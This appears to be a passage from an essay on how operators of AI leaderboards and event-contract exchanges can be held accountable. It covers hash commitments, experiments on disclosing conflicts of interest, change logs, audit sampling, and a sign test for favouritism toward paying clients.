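Some secrets help keep scores accurate. A leaderboard that hides its test questions keeps companies from training on them, and Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data showed how much such training can raise a score. The Ladder also withholds information, but it does so under a published rule.

Surveillance is similar. If an exchange announced that it investigates any account that moves a price by more than 10 points in an hour, a manipulator would move it by nine. In auctions, Akbarpour and Li note that hiding the winner's identity can help break up a conspiracy among bidders, because a member can outbid the others without being identified.

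If an exchange keeps its criteria for intervening secret, it can ignore its affiliate's suspicious trades and say that they didn't meet those criteria. Outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise from prices alone. *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) explains that investigators usually look for departures from normal trading, which they establish from similar assets or from a period without manipulation. Many event contracts have neither, because each concerns a different event and lasts only weeks or months. The people with inside information also differ from one contract to the next.

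An operator can often keep details secret for a while and still be accountable. It could publish a cryptographic hash of its surveillance thresholds today and the thresholds themselves once it has replaced them, so that outsiders can check that the two match. It should add random text to the file before hashing it, or outsiders could try every plausible threshold until one matched. A leaderboard could do the same with its questions, releasing them when it retires them. Japan's finance ministry already publishes its secret currency purchases after a delay.

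An operator should announce in advance what powers it has, what they are for and when it will publish the details of each intervention. It needn't announce every intervention before making it. If an operator can choose the publication date later, it may wait until nobody is interested.

### Does it help to disclose a conflict of interest?

The CFTC's plan to notify customers about affiliated market makers in each trading session assumes that people can protect themselves from a conflict of interest if they know about it, but experiments give reasons to doubt this.

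Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in six jars. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Before estimating, they received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators with a conflicted adviser read a note, in large bold type, explaining how the adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation gives these results:

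| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 higher. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said, and because they felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned. The estimators did move further from the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

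The results are a little odd because people tended to undervalue the jars even without a conflict. Hidden exaggeration therefore did estimators little harm. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were further off. The drop in pay was also borderline statistically significant.

Disclosure's effect on advisers has replicated better than its effect on the people they advise. In a follow-up study that Cain and colleagues published in 2011, advisers made recommendations about house prices. When Sunita Sah repeated the study, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Her own data showed little or no effect on advisees, but when she pooled both studies, advisees were financially worse off with disclosure.

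Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice they distrust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Most advisers earned a reward only if the participant picked the worse lottery, and most of these advisers recommended it. When advisers hid the reward, 52% of participants followed the advice. When advisers disclosed it, 81% did, although they trusted the advisers less, because they didn't want to deprive them of the reward. In a later version, 84% followed the advice if the adviser disclosed the reward, but only 52% did if a third party disclosed it.

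This pressure probably matters less on an exchange, where traders don't meet the market maker face to face. A trial at the Cleveland Clinic may be a better guide. Some of its roughly 1,900 patients received a letter before their appointment about their doctor's financial ties to industry. Sah reports that 57% of those who received the letter knew about the ties afterwards. But the recipients trusted their doctors as much as other patients did and were no more likely to miss or cancel an appointment.

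Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made dishonesty unusually easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback later often showed advisees that the adviser had lied. In another, advisees could punish bad advice with certainty. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has an interest in defending them, but the explanation fits Akbarpour and Li's theory well, because disclosure works when bad advice has no innocent explanation.

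A record of an affiliated market maker's quotes would rule out some of the many innocent explanations that a notice about the affiliate leaves open. Deck and Tracy, who also used coin jars, suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a trader can't go elsewhere if only one exchange lists the stadium contract.

### Four kinds of record

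The simplest check is a dated promise. In December 2024, after Cohere had asked about sampling, Chatbot Arena's organisers published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate. Singh and colleagues thought they still saw disparities, which they could compare with the policy. But outsiders need data to make that comparison, and it can be hard to tell which promise applies. Two versions of Arena's policy are online at different addresses, and only the one dated April 2026 mentions extra sampling for new and leading models. If operators publish fingerprints of their rules instead, one could publish fingerprints of five different rules and later reveal whichever rule it liked, so it should have to reveal all of them.

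Change logs let outsiders see when an operator changed its rules. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI models on puzzle games, changed its scoring in April 2026. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* lists the old and new rules, along with version codes for the games that changed. The new rules compare models with the median human on each level instead of the second-best, and let them earn up to 1.15 times the human baseline instead of 1.0. Both scoring changes make high scores easier to reach, so a reader of the log would know not to compare a March score directly with a May one.

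A log can only include what the operator treats as a change, so no log would record an operator's decision to leave alone an error that helped a client. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models and changes of method, and refers readers to GitHub for retired models. This is an improvement on early 2025, when the official list left out most of the retired models that Singh and colleagues counted.

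Publishing the number with and without an intervention lets readers see its effect. When LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced style control, it printed the two rankings side by side. This works well for a formula applied to votes already cast, but badly for trading. When the stadium operator sold contracts to push the price from 70 cents to 40, other traders saw the new price and changed their orders, so nobody knows what the price would have been without the sale. The comparison also doesn't show any corrections the operator tried and rejected.

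An outside auditor can see things the public can't, such as traders' identities, secret thresholds and internal emails. But auditors usually examine only a sample. Suppose an operator made 1,000 discretionary changes, of which ten were improper. An auditor who examines 20 at random has an 82% chance of missing all ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to examine about 260.

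The operator usually also pays the auditor, as banks paid the agencies that rated their CDOs. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a related problem, in which a central bank issues either its official report or, with some probability, whatever message the country's leader chooses. Investors can't tell which one they are reading. Readers of a clean audit report have the same difficulty unless they can see what the auditor examined and who could have stopped her.

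### Seventeen out of twenty

A set of changes may lack an innocent explanation even when each change has one. Suppose a leaderboard's operator made 20 discretionary changes last year, of which 17 helped paying clients and three helped companies that don't pay. If a coin toss had decided which group each change helped, at least 17 would have helped clients in 1,351 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns, or about 0.13% of the time.

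An outsider can do this sign test with a complete list of changes and a list of clients, without an estimate of the right ranking or evidence of motive. The 0.13% is the probability that an honest operator would have a record like this, not the probability that this operator is honest. Out of 1,000 honest operators, one or two would probably have such a record.

The coin toss may also be the wrong comparison. Clients might be the biggest companies, which release the most models and so run into the most problems. If 75% of honest changes would help a client anyway, there is a 23% chance of getting 17 or more. The test should then compare clients with similar companies that don't pay. Griffin and Tang had to rule out similar innocent explanations for the credit rating agency's adjustments.

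The changes may also not be independent. If the 20 changes came from five decisions that each affected four models, the operator made only five choices. Even if all five favoured clients, that would happen by chance 3% of the time.

Clients might also report more errors than other companies do. Suppose the operator fixes every genuine error that a company reports, and clients have staff who report every error that hurts them. Each correction is right, but unreported errors that hurt other companies stay in the ranking. The sign test would rightly flag this, even though nobody made an improper change. The remedy would be to search for errors in every model's results, not to reverse the corrections.

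The test also misses a lot. The result starts to look suspicious when roughly 15 of 20 changes favour clients, but an operator that favours clients 70% of the time has only a 42% chance of reaching 15 or more. An operator that steers only the one change that decides first place will almost certainly pass.

An operator that knows about the test can also beat it. After making 17 changes that help clients and three that don't, it could make 14 trivial changes that each take a tenth of a point from a client, bringing the count to 17 against 17. Weighting each change by how far it moved the ranking would expose this, but only if the operator had published the ranking with and without each change.
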